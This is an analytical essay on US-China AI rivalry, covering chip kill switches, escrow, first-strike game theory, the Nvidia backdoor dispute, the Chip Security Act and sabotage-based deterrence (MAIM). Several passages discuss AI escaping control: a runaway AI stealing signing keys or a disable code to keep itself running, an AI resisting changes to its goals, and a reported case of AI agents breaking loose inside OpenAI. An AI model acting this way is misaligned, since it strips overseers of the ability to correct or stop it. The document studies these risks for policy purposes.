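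Sunk costs can show that a state is willing to fight, but they are a poor way to show restraint. Suppose a state is about to gain overwhelming power, and its rival will attack unless reassured. Each side would lose 30 in a war now. An aggressive state would later gain 100 by crushing its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing from doing so.

The restrained state would pay up to 30 to prevent the war. The aggressive state would pay up to 130, because peace would save it 30 and let it take the 100 later. The aggressive state can therefore match any payment the restrained state would make, so the payment doesn't show the rival which kind of state it faces. A larger payment would deter the restrained state before the aggressive one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since both kinds of state pay them whatever they do later.

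Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalise the breach itself. If the penalty were more than 100, even an aggressive state would do better to leave its rival alone. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of state it faced, but it wouldn't need to. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries would have little power to punish a United States that dominated them.

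Governments also change, and if a restrained state is too likely to turn aggressive later, its rival will prefer to fight now. Patell and Guest calculate the highest chance the rival can accept as the loss from a war now divided by the loss from being crushed later. If those losses are 30 and 100, the limit is 30 per cent. If the loss from being crushed is 1,000, the limit falls to 3 per cent. This limit applies when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, since a large enough penalty would work whoever was in charge.

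Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. For example, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems, or give Congress more control over first strikes. Together, such measures might lead a rival that was unsure of America's intentions to see attacking as riskier than not attacking.

Under one kind of foreclosure guarantee, each state's AI systems would refuse to help crush the rival. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and each state would find it hard to confirm that the other had no secret model without the restriction. A kill switch built into chips avoids the first problem because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

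A mutual kill switch does not solve what Patell and Guest call the succession problem. An AI that the rival can stop might help design a more powerful one that the rival cannot stop. In principle, each system could refuse to work on a successor unless the rival could stop that one too. But then the system would also resist changes to its goals, which engineers might need to make if those goals turned out to be dangerous.

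### Escrow and automatic degradation

In an escrow arrangement, a state hands something valuable to a third party and loses it if it breaks the agreement. A state that wants to be believed can use escrow to put up a large penalty in advance.

Patell and Guest identify several difficulties:

- If the state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack afterwards.
- A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.
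- A state strong enough to crush its rival might also be strong enough to take its deposit back by force.

AI chips might make a better deposit than money. The United States could keep many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so it would have less reason to ask for them back. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent that, the United States would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time.

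The host would in effect hold a kill switch over part of America's computing power. The United States would probably accept this more readily than giving the switch to China, but it only works if the host is willing to use it. If the United States values crushing its rival at 100 and the host has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the chips in time, the United States must value the chips at more than 200 to be deterred. It could also build more chips at home, so the deposit might have to grow every year for its destruction to remain a serious loss.

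With automatic degradation, equipment disables an attacking state's own assets when it detects a forbidden attack. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres after an American first strike. This avoids the risk that a host might be too afraid to act. It resembles a coupled shutdown, except that only the attacker's assets are disabled.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a rough precedent. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and the earlier UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Because restoring the sanctions required no vote, a permanent member could not use its veto to protect Iran.

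A kill switch that disables an attacker's data centres would have to recognise an attack, and an enemy could try to fake the evidence of one. If the enemy succeeded, the switch would disable the victim's data centres just when the victim needed them. An override would protect against this, but a state that really had attacked could use it to escape the penalty. A milder penalty, such as a month-long lock, would make a false trigger easier to bear but would also deter less.

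A kill switch with a 2 per cent chance of tripping falsely each year has about an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten years. If deterring an attack required a penalty of 100 units, an innocent state would lose an average of 2 units a year to false trips. It might accept that loss to avoid a war, but probably not if it thought war was unlikely.

Patell and Guest consider both ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would now give up so much sovereignty. Escrow seems more practical, since governments could try it with a few chips without agreeing on how a machine should recognise an attack.

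### Does racing defeat itself?

All these devices are meant to make restraint more attractive than racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that restraint is already the more attractive choice for any government that accepts the usual case for a race. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating in three ways.

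One risk of racing to build superintelligence is war. If American superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. China might not attack if it did not understand the danger, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to work in secret, though a project that size would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. If China could steal American research, it could keep pace, but security good enough to stop the theft would make an attack more tempting.

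Racing also makes losing control more likely. A state would gain a decisive advantage before others could respond only if its AI improved extremely quickly, leaving engineers little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the state lost control of an AI able to defeat foreign armies, that AI could also defeat the state's own army.

Finally, a state that won the race could still lose its political system, because the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. For example, an American project meant to protect democracy from China could make a coup at home much easier.

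The argument is strongest against people who want a race because they expect the winner to dominate the world. It is weaker against a government that expects a modest lead and little danger. With a U(W) of 1.3, a P(doom) of 2 per cent and a P(W|D) of 0.8, Aarne and Petrie's formula gives a payoff of 1.02, so such a government would still gain slightly by cheating.

Katzke and Futerman also accept that a frightened state may race even when it knows the danger. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, leading to either Chinese domination or loss of control. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so building superintelligence looks safer. Inspections could reverse the choice by convincing the United States that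 the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent.

They are fairly optimistic that inspections could do this, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that look different from ordinary civilian ones. They add that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

Other writers think states will race even when they expect to lose by it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the decision to deploy AGI as an option, like the right to drill an oil well now or later. Waiting is normally valuable because it gives a developer time to reduce the danger. But if the winner takes nearly everything, a developer that waits may lose the prize to a rival. In the model's "suicide region", developers deploy early even though their expected result, after allowing for the risk, is negative.

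Suppose, for example, that each state values winning at 100, losing to a rival at −100 and a catastrophe at −200. If one state races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20 per cent chance. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 per cent, and if there is none, each state is equally likely to win.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −120, 40 |
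| **A races** | 40, −120 | −60, −60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and expect to lose 60.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States and China are already in this position. In its account, both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Trust cannot stop such a race, so they would have to change the incentives behind it. The commentary weighs the risk of a shared catastrophe against certain defeat, but defeat is certain only if the rival races, which an agreement is meant to prevent.

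The two sides disagree about what a state should do if its rival holds back. In the table, a state that races against a waiting rival gains 40. Katzke and Futerman think that war, loss of control and domestic tyranny make that figure negative, while the pessimists think the gains from winning are large enough to keep it positive. Game theory alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how much power it would bring.

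Governments could also change the figure by sharing the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that giving the loser a large enough share closes the suicide region. If the winner in the table had to give the loser 60, winning would be worth 40 and losing would cost 40. Racing alone would then have an expected payoff of −8, so each state would rather wait as long as the other did. Each would still race if it expected the other to race.

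A promise to share after winning would face the commitment problem, so states would have to share before any of them won. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would not run a new model until its developer had shared it with the other states, but think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model.

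## Using the switch as a weapon against the rival

The more a country's banks, factories and armed forces rely on AI, the more damage a rival could do by shutting that AI down when there is no real emergency. A state might press the switch to get ahead in the AI race, or threaten to press it to win concessions. Somebody else might also steal the switch.

### First use, extortion and theft

If the United States led China in AI by three months and China shut down American chips for six months, Chinese laboratories could take the lead, unless the United States shut down Chinese chips in return. The temptation to use the switch this way is greatest for a state that expects to lose the race soon, because it has the least to gain from holding back.

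Extortion can work without anyone pressing the switch. Suppose the United States would lose 200 units from a shutdown, and China would lose 60 through reduced trade and American retaliation. If Washington sees a 30 per cent chance that China will carry out its threat, its expected loss is 0.3 × 200 = 60 units, and it should be willing to make any concession that would lose it less than that. Washington could make the same threat against Beijing, but the state that depends less on AI has more bargaining power. A state can also apply this pressure more slowly by refusing to renew expiring licences.

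A threat also needs a believable promise to hold back if the victim gives in. A kill switch makes that promise hard to believe, because the victim's chips will still have the same lock after it gives in. A government that expects endless demands may press its own switch now. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an essay on the 1960 book, quotes Schelling's warning that too great a capacity for surprise attack may lead the other side to strike first.

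If the chips shut down on an "off" command, anyone who steals the command can stop them at once. If the chips instead need signed licences to operate, a stolen signing key only lets the thief keep them running. Licences are therefore safer against sabotage, but a runaway AI that stole a key could use it to stay on.

Theft of a shutdown command could also start a conflict between the two governments. If criminals used a stolen Chinese command to stop American chips, Washington would probably blame Beijing and retaliate with its own switch.

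### The fear of being second

A state that wants peace may press first if it fears its rival is about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear could increase the other's even when both were rational. In his opening example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

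The same thing can happen when each state can switch off the other's AI. Suppose each state gets 100 points if neither uses its switch. If only one does, it gets 80, because it gains a lead but loses trade and goodwill, and the other state gets 10. If both do, each gets 40.

| | B waits | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 100, 100 | 10, 80 |
| **A presses** | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

Let *s* be the probability that A gives to B pressing. Waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *s*) + 10*s* to A, and pressing is worth 80 × (1 − *s*) + 40*s*. Pressing is therefore better when:

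*s* > 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4

A loses 20 by pressing if B would have waited, and saves 30 by pressing if B would have pressed anyway. Once A thinks B is more than 40 per cent likely to press, waiting is no longer rational, even though A would much rather have peace. If pressing alone were worth 95, the threshold would fall to about 14 per cent. If it were worth more than 100, A would press even if it were certain that B would wait.

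Schelling called the growth of such fears a "multiplier" effect. In a simple version, each government sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will press for reasons of its own. Each also knows that the other is nervous, but doesn't know how much fear it can bear before pressing. If each percentage point of fear on one side raises its chance of pressing by half a point, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 per cent. That is below the threshold, so both wait. If each point adds 0.8 of a point instead, the same 10 per cent grows to 50 per cent, and both press.

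A slower switch greatly weakens the incentive to press first. If chips stop gradually over a week as their licences run out, the victim has days in which to stop renewing the attacker's licences. Pressing first might then be worth only 50, and being attacked first might be worth 35. With those values, the threshold rises to 50 / (50 + 5), or about 91 per cent. Nuclear strategists wanted missiles that could survive a first strike for the same reason. Each state would need licence-signing equipment that worked without the AI its rival could stop.

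The fastest switch would be the best for stopping a runaway AI, but also the most tempting to use in a surprise attack. One compromise would be to make narrow stops fast and broad ones slow. China could then isolate one American system within minutes, but stopping all the chips in the United States would take a week.

Evidence of peaceful intentions would help too. Schelling mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's paradox that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since only they could convince its enemy that it was not preparing an attack. In an AI agreement, each side could let the other's officials sit in the rooms where it signs licences, so that they would notice if it started stockpiling licences for its own chips.

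### Stopping both sides at once

Most of the gain from a surprise attack would disappear if neither state could shut down the other's chips without shutting down its own. The two governments could arrange this by, for example, signing one weekly list that renewed the licences of all the chips in both countries.

On the table's scale, any press would now leave both states with 40. Waiting is worth 100 if the rival waits and 40 if it presses, so waiting is better than pressing unless the rival is certain to press, when both choices are worth 40. A state no longer has reason to fear being second, because it would end up no worse off than the first. Extortion also becomes harder, because a government would have to threaten its own economy to threaten its rival's.

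This works best when the two states are about equally advanced and equally dependent on AI. A state that expected a payoff of only 30 from letting the race continue would still press the switch to get 40. A state that used little AI might lose almost nothing from a shutdown that crippled its rival.

Coupling also makes a government hesitate when only the other side's AI is misbehaving. Suppose Chinese officials suspect that an American system has escaped, and expect 100 units of harm to China if they are right and do nothing. With a reciprocal switch, stopping American chips does China 5 units of harm through lost business, whether or not the emergency is real, so China should press the switch once the probability of an escape passes 5 per cent. With a coupled switch, China also loses the use of its own AI. If that raises the harm from pressing to 40 units, China should wait until the probability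 passes 40 per cent. At a probability of 20 per cent, China would therefore stop the American system if the switch were reciprocal, but leave it running if the switch were coupled.

A coupled switch could also let either state isolate a single suspect system on the other side without affecting its own systems, while any wider shutdown would stop both sides. The states would need to agree on how many systems one government could isolate at a time, so that it couldn't cripple its rival this way.

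Hidden reserves are a more serious problem. Suppose each country has a million chips under the switch, and China secretly has another 100,000 outside it. The extra chips give China a lead of only 10 per cent before a shutdown, but afterwards China would be the only country with any advanced AI computing, so it may gain a great deal by triggering one.

If Washington suspected that Beijing had a secret reserve of chips, it wouldn't gain by pressing the switch first, because its own chips would stop either way. It would do better to build a secret reserve of its own. Beijing would then have the same reason to add to its reserve, and over time the switch would stop less and less of either country's AI.

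### Missiles that nobody can call back

A test missile usually carries explosives that a range safety officer can set off by radio if the missile flies off course. Officers used the same kind of system in 1986 to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters after the shuttle broke apart. Operational nuclear missiles generally have no such device.

Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser on why the US Strategic Air Command refused to fit its missiles with a self-destruct mechanism. The command feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. Its commander, General Thomas Power, argued that merely having a recall or self-destruct mechanism would give knowledgeable agents a way to turn the weapons into duds.

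Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, made the case for changing this in the journal *Science & Global Security*. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement already obliged each superpower to make every effort to destroy a missile it had launched by mistake. Yet he could find no official American study of how to do it. He proposed a system that would work like this:

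1. Satellites or sensors near the silos detect every launch and report it to a control centre.
2. Officials with the authority to order a launch decide whether this one was legitimate. An intercontinental missile's flight gives them about 20 minutes.
3. If it was not, the centre sends a secret number through a satellite to the missile.
4. The missile compares this with a number stored on board. If they match, the warhead destroys itself in space.
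5. The centre tells the target country where and when to look, so that it can see that the warhead is gone.

The last step matters because disarming the warhead without it, though cheaper, would not convince the target country, which might retaliate before the missile arrived. Frankel calculated that the satellite's transmitter would need at most 12 watts, so the radio equipment was not an obstacle.

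Frankel took the danger of stolen codes seriously. A code of 32 ones and zeros has more than four billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have only about one chance in 43 million of finding it. To limit the risk from espionage, he suggested changing the codes regularly, storing those for different groups of missiles in different places, and splitting each code so that a thief would have to steal from two or more centres.

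He also proposed a "disable code" for use once a president had irrevocably decided to fire. It would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism, making any code the enemy had stolen useless. But Frankel would not use it for missiles fired on only a warning of attack, because keeping the mechanism active would give leaders time to discover a false alarm. Those missiles would remain exposed to a stolen code during flight. Frankel conceded that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero.

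Frankel noted that each superpower would benefit if the other installed the system. Retired submarine commanders were uneasy about the added complexity but somewhat preferred the system to permissive action links (PALs), which could keep them from firing at all.

Power's objection applies more strongly to AI, because under reciprocal control the rival would already have the code. Adding a second code to disable the switch wouldn't solve this. A state that sent the disable code would immediately be leaving the agreement, and a rival that expected this would have a strong reason to use the switch first. A runaway AI that obtained the disable code could also use it to protect itself.

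### The dispute over switches in Nvidia's chips

China has already objected to the possibility of an American switch. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that in July 2025, soon after Washington lifted restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor (a hidden way in). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the regulator was concerned that the chips might have "tracking and positioning" functions.

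Nvidia replied the following week, in English and Chinese. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips have any of these and argues that they never should, because a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such a switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for the government to read them. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and users lost confidence in it.

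Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position because it wanted to sell chips in both countries. Its argument is strongest against a secret switch with a single owner. An agreed switch would be public and could require several signatures, although it would still attract hackers.

Castro had raised other objections in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, a response for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to proposals from RAND and CNAS for licences that would let American authorities disable smuggled chips. He argued that foreign buyers would worry that Washington could shut down their computing whenever it liked, and that even close allies might find that hard to accept. He also argued that American chips would cost more and lose customers to foreign competitors. Castro saw a double standard, because American officials were worried that China could remotely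 disable connected cars and port cranes in the United States.

A mutual switch would answer the charge of a double standard, because American chips would carry the same lock. But Castro expects American policymakers to be outraged by such foreign control, so a mutual switch might be harder to get accepted in Washington than the original proposal. The June 2026 order to Anthropic has made foreign buyers' fears more concrete. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes such orders as an effective kill switch for American models and thinks they will make it harder to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models.

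Congress has meanwhile moved towards tracking chips without disabling them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced that May, would have required exported AI chips to verify their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. An earlier version would also have required officials to assess further measures, including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that a House committee approved the bill 42 to 0.

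The wording has since become more cautious. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June for the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden. Owners might comply through inspections, signed statements or a "ping", in which a computer at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second cannot have come from more than 150 kilometres away. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States.

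Huizenga's text adds that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. That seems too strong, because a law that doesn't order officials to require something may still leave them free to require it under other powers, and Huizenga's text allows the department to add "enhanced" mechanisms later. The fund is right that checking a chip's location doesn't stop it from working, but Chinese officials reading Huizenga's text might reasonably want a clearer promise.

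The chip industry's position has also shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for American government audits. In its 2025 post, Nvidia had defended only optional software that users control.

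By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Beijing had denounced the plan to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of the other two bills would bar Nvidia from selling its more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

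None of this creates a mutual switch. If the bills pass, American officials will know more about where exported chips are, but China will learn nothing about chips in the United States. China will also have more reason to make its own chips, which an American lock could not affect.

### Chips from two blocs, open designs and protected systems

Rivals would have to trust a shared lock before putting it on their chips. Aarne and Petrie's two-processor design guards against hidden flaws but not against a surprise attack, because either bloc's processor can stop the chip on its own. Requiring a stop signal from both processors would prevent this, but the chip would more often fail to stop when it should.

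The part that compares the two processors also needs protection from tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest enclosing it in several nested protective casings, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could make the casings for the other's chips, since it would want them to be as hard to open as possible. They advise against having each bloc make the processors for the other's chips, because a bloc could build a deliberate flaw into the licence mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways. Countries outside both blocs could trust a two-bloc chip as long as they didn't expect the blocs to conspire.

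Open designs address the suspicion behind China's summons of Nvidia, because engineers anywhere could read the plans and would have a better chance of finding a secret off command. Aarne and Petrie point to open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security hardware, and seL4, the core of a highly secure operating system. Engineers could still miss subtle weaknesses, especially in the physical defences, which are harder to check than software. Aarne and Petrie therefore see a case for the two sides to design those parts jointly from the start and justify every choice to each other. Independent researchers could also attack randomly chosen chips to look for flaws.

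An open design can show that a chip has no second, secret switch, but a rival could still misuse the agreed one.

The harm from misuse would be smaller if the switch could not reach hospitals, power grids or nuclear command. Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses its processors. Huizenga's amendment would exempt much of this equipment because it covers only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres. But a hospital may rent computing in a data centre that serves thousands of other customers, so labelling the hospital's own machines as exempt would not protect everything it needs.

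Nuclear command is the clearest case for an exemption. If an American shutdown disabled China's missile-warning computers, Chinese officers might think a nuclear attack had begun. Washington should therefore want those computers to be beyond the reach of its own switch. But China would be very unlikely to let American inspectors examine them, so it could hide other AI work under the same exemption.

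Exemptions also have to stay small. If a country had two million H100s and exempted 5 per cent, it could use the 100,000 exempt chips to quickly finish a training run that the draft superintelligence agreement would ban. A safer rule would split the exempt chips into separate clusters of no more than 16, the draft's limit. Hospitals and grid operators could keep small clusters on site, running only models that both states had approved.

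In the earlier table, suppose exemptions raise the victim's payoff from 10 to 40 and the payoff when both press from 40 to 50, and lower the payoff for pressing alone from 80 to 70. The probability a state must assign to its rival pressing before it should press first then rises from 40 per cent to 30 / (30 + 10), or 75 per cent. Both states would have less to fear from each other, but a runaway AI that got into the exempt clusters could keep running there.

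## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, without an agreement

Rival states can stop each other's AI projects without any agreement, by damaging them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) made this the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

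They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that could disarm everyone else, and that a state that lost control of superintelligence would endanger everyone, including itself. Other states would be in danger either way, so they would try to sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expects this, none has much reason to bid for dominance.

### How the regime would work

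Each state would watch the other's AI projects, at first mainly by spying, and tell the other which kinds it would not tolerate. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people and build their own successors. A data centre that only runs consumer services would be acceptable.

If a rival crossed the line, the response would begin with covert sabotage, to give the rival a chance to back down. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, military strikes on AI facilities, and finally attacks on other targets.

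The regime also needs both sides to stay vulnerable. They would avoid hardening their AI projects too heavily against attack and build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would keep discussing which AI activities would provoke sabotage, and might later add inspections.

Under MAIM, a state would disable a threatening AI project before it was complete, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM doesn't depend on such retaliation. They hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

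It was not clear at first whether this was a prediction or a recommendation, a complaint made by Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later separated the two and put odds on the prediction, assuming that the United States leads:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
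- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these figures gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgement, and the steps are not fully independent because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

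### Whether rivals can see enough

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that cost far less than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report it, and the work is harder to watch because it is spread over many laboratories and sites.

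A false alarm or a missed project could be disastrous. If China bought chips for a nationwide cloud service and the United States mistook this for a superintelligence project, the United States might attack needlessly. If it missed a real project, it might never get another chance to respond.

Spying can also lead to theft, because an agent who can see a rival's research well enough to judge it can often steal it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts such theft as a mild form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states, but the victim would probably see it as an attempt to win the race.

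OpenAI's troubles in 2026 suggest that outsiders may learn late about important events inside an AI company. According to the essay *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written a year after the book of the same name, AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company disclosed this only at the end of July. The public learned in August that it was worse than OpenAI had first implied. A foreign intelligence service might have known sooner, but it would have had to work out whether this was an accident or a deliberate project.

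Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a state that has publicly threatened to sabotage certain projects must also either act on doubtful evidence or let its threat lose credibility.

They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. David Abecassis finds this circular in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives his own views and not the institute's. A state can only threaten to respond to something it can detect, and it may need the inspections to detect it. He suggests that a state might avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail. But a state may not depend entirely on inspections, because Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that security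 at most laboratories was lax enough in 2025 for ordinary spying to reveal a good deal.

### Where the line would run

Even a state with excellent spies would need to know what to look for. Abecassis thinks a red line at fully automated AI research is about as late as one could be drawn, leaving little time to respond if recursive self-improvement takes only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If the faster estimate is right, a rival would have to detect the process, agree on a response and carry it out in less time than governments usually take to make an important decision.

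Laboratories could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. People might do a little less of the research each month, with no particular month marking the start of full automation. Setting the line earlier would give more warning, but it would also cover ordinary commercial development, because a model that programs better for paying customers is usually better at AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, especially as they keep improving it after its main training.

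Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney points out that Russian jets and drones near NATO countries hold back, although nobody has said exactly what would get them shot down. But a cyberattack on a power grid and a jet in foreign airspace are recognisably hostile, while AI research is a commercial activity, and a company could cross an unstated line without its own government noticing.

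Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, mild sabotage can show a rival what will not be tolerated. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the risk alone deters. These claims are hard to reconcile, since sabotage conveys a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage and knows who did it. A laboratory that blamed faulty equipment would repair it and carry on.

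Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see and to stop. But this would delay many of AI's benefits, and few governments would accept that just to make a threat clearer.

The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that there will be any decisive moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. If he is right, states cannot draw a clear line, but they also have less reason to attack, because no single step would let one state dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and much of the dispute over MAIM depends on which forecast is right.

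### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A state can deter a rival by convincing it that its plan will fail (deterrence by denial) or that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds (deterrence by punishment). MAIM relies mainly on denial, which is usually less dangerous but works only if the plan is nearly certain to fail.

Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay AI development. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the few war games he had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. He had seen no case in which sabotage halted development, though these were only exercises. A state that is only delayed can try again. If each attempt to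 build superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, a state that tries five times has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller object that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Both can be right, since a leading project may need only a few of those sites, though that would change if developers learned to spread training over many smaller ones.

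Better protection of AI projects could make matters worse. If the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. A worried state would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a state has little to lose by going ahead, because stopping its own project sets it back about as much as having a rival wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even then, because a determined rival might turn to less risky research methods and would have to divert money from AI to protection. They also argue that if it hardened its laboratories and refused to talk, others would know that its intentions were hostile. That inference is unreliable, because a state might harden its laboratories to keep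 out criminals or because a rival had threatened to sabotage them.

### Whether a state would dare to attack

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres, which would weaken the case for MAIM.

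Training an AI model is normal, but firing missiles at a data centre would outrage most governments. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change once officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The RAND critics call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. That argument might justify an attack to the attacker's allies. But escalation depends on how the victim sees the attack, and a government that had just lost its largest data centre would be unlikely to see it as self-defence.

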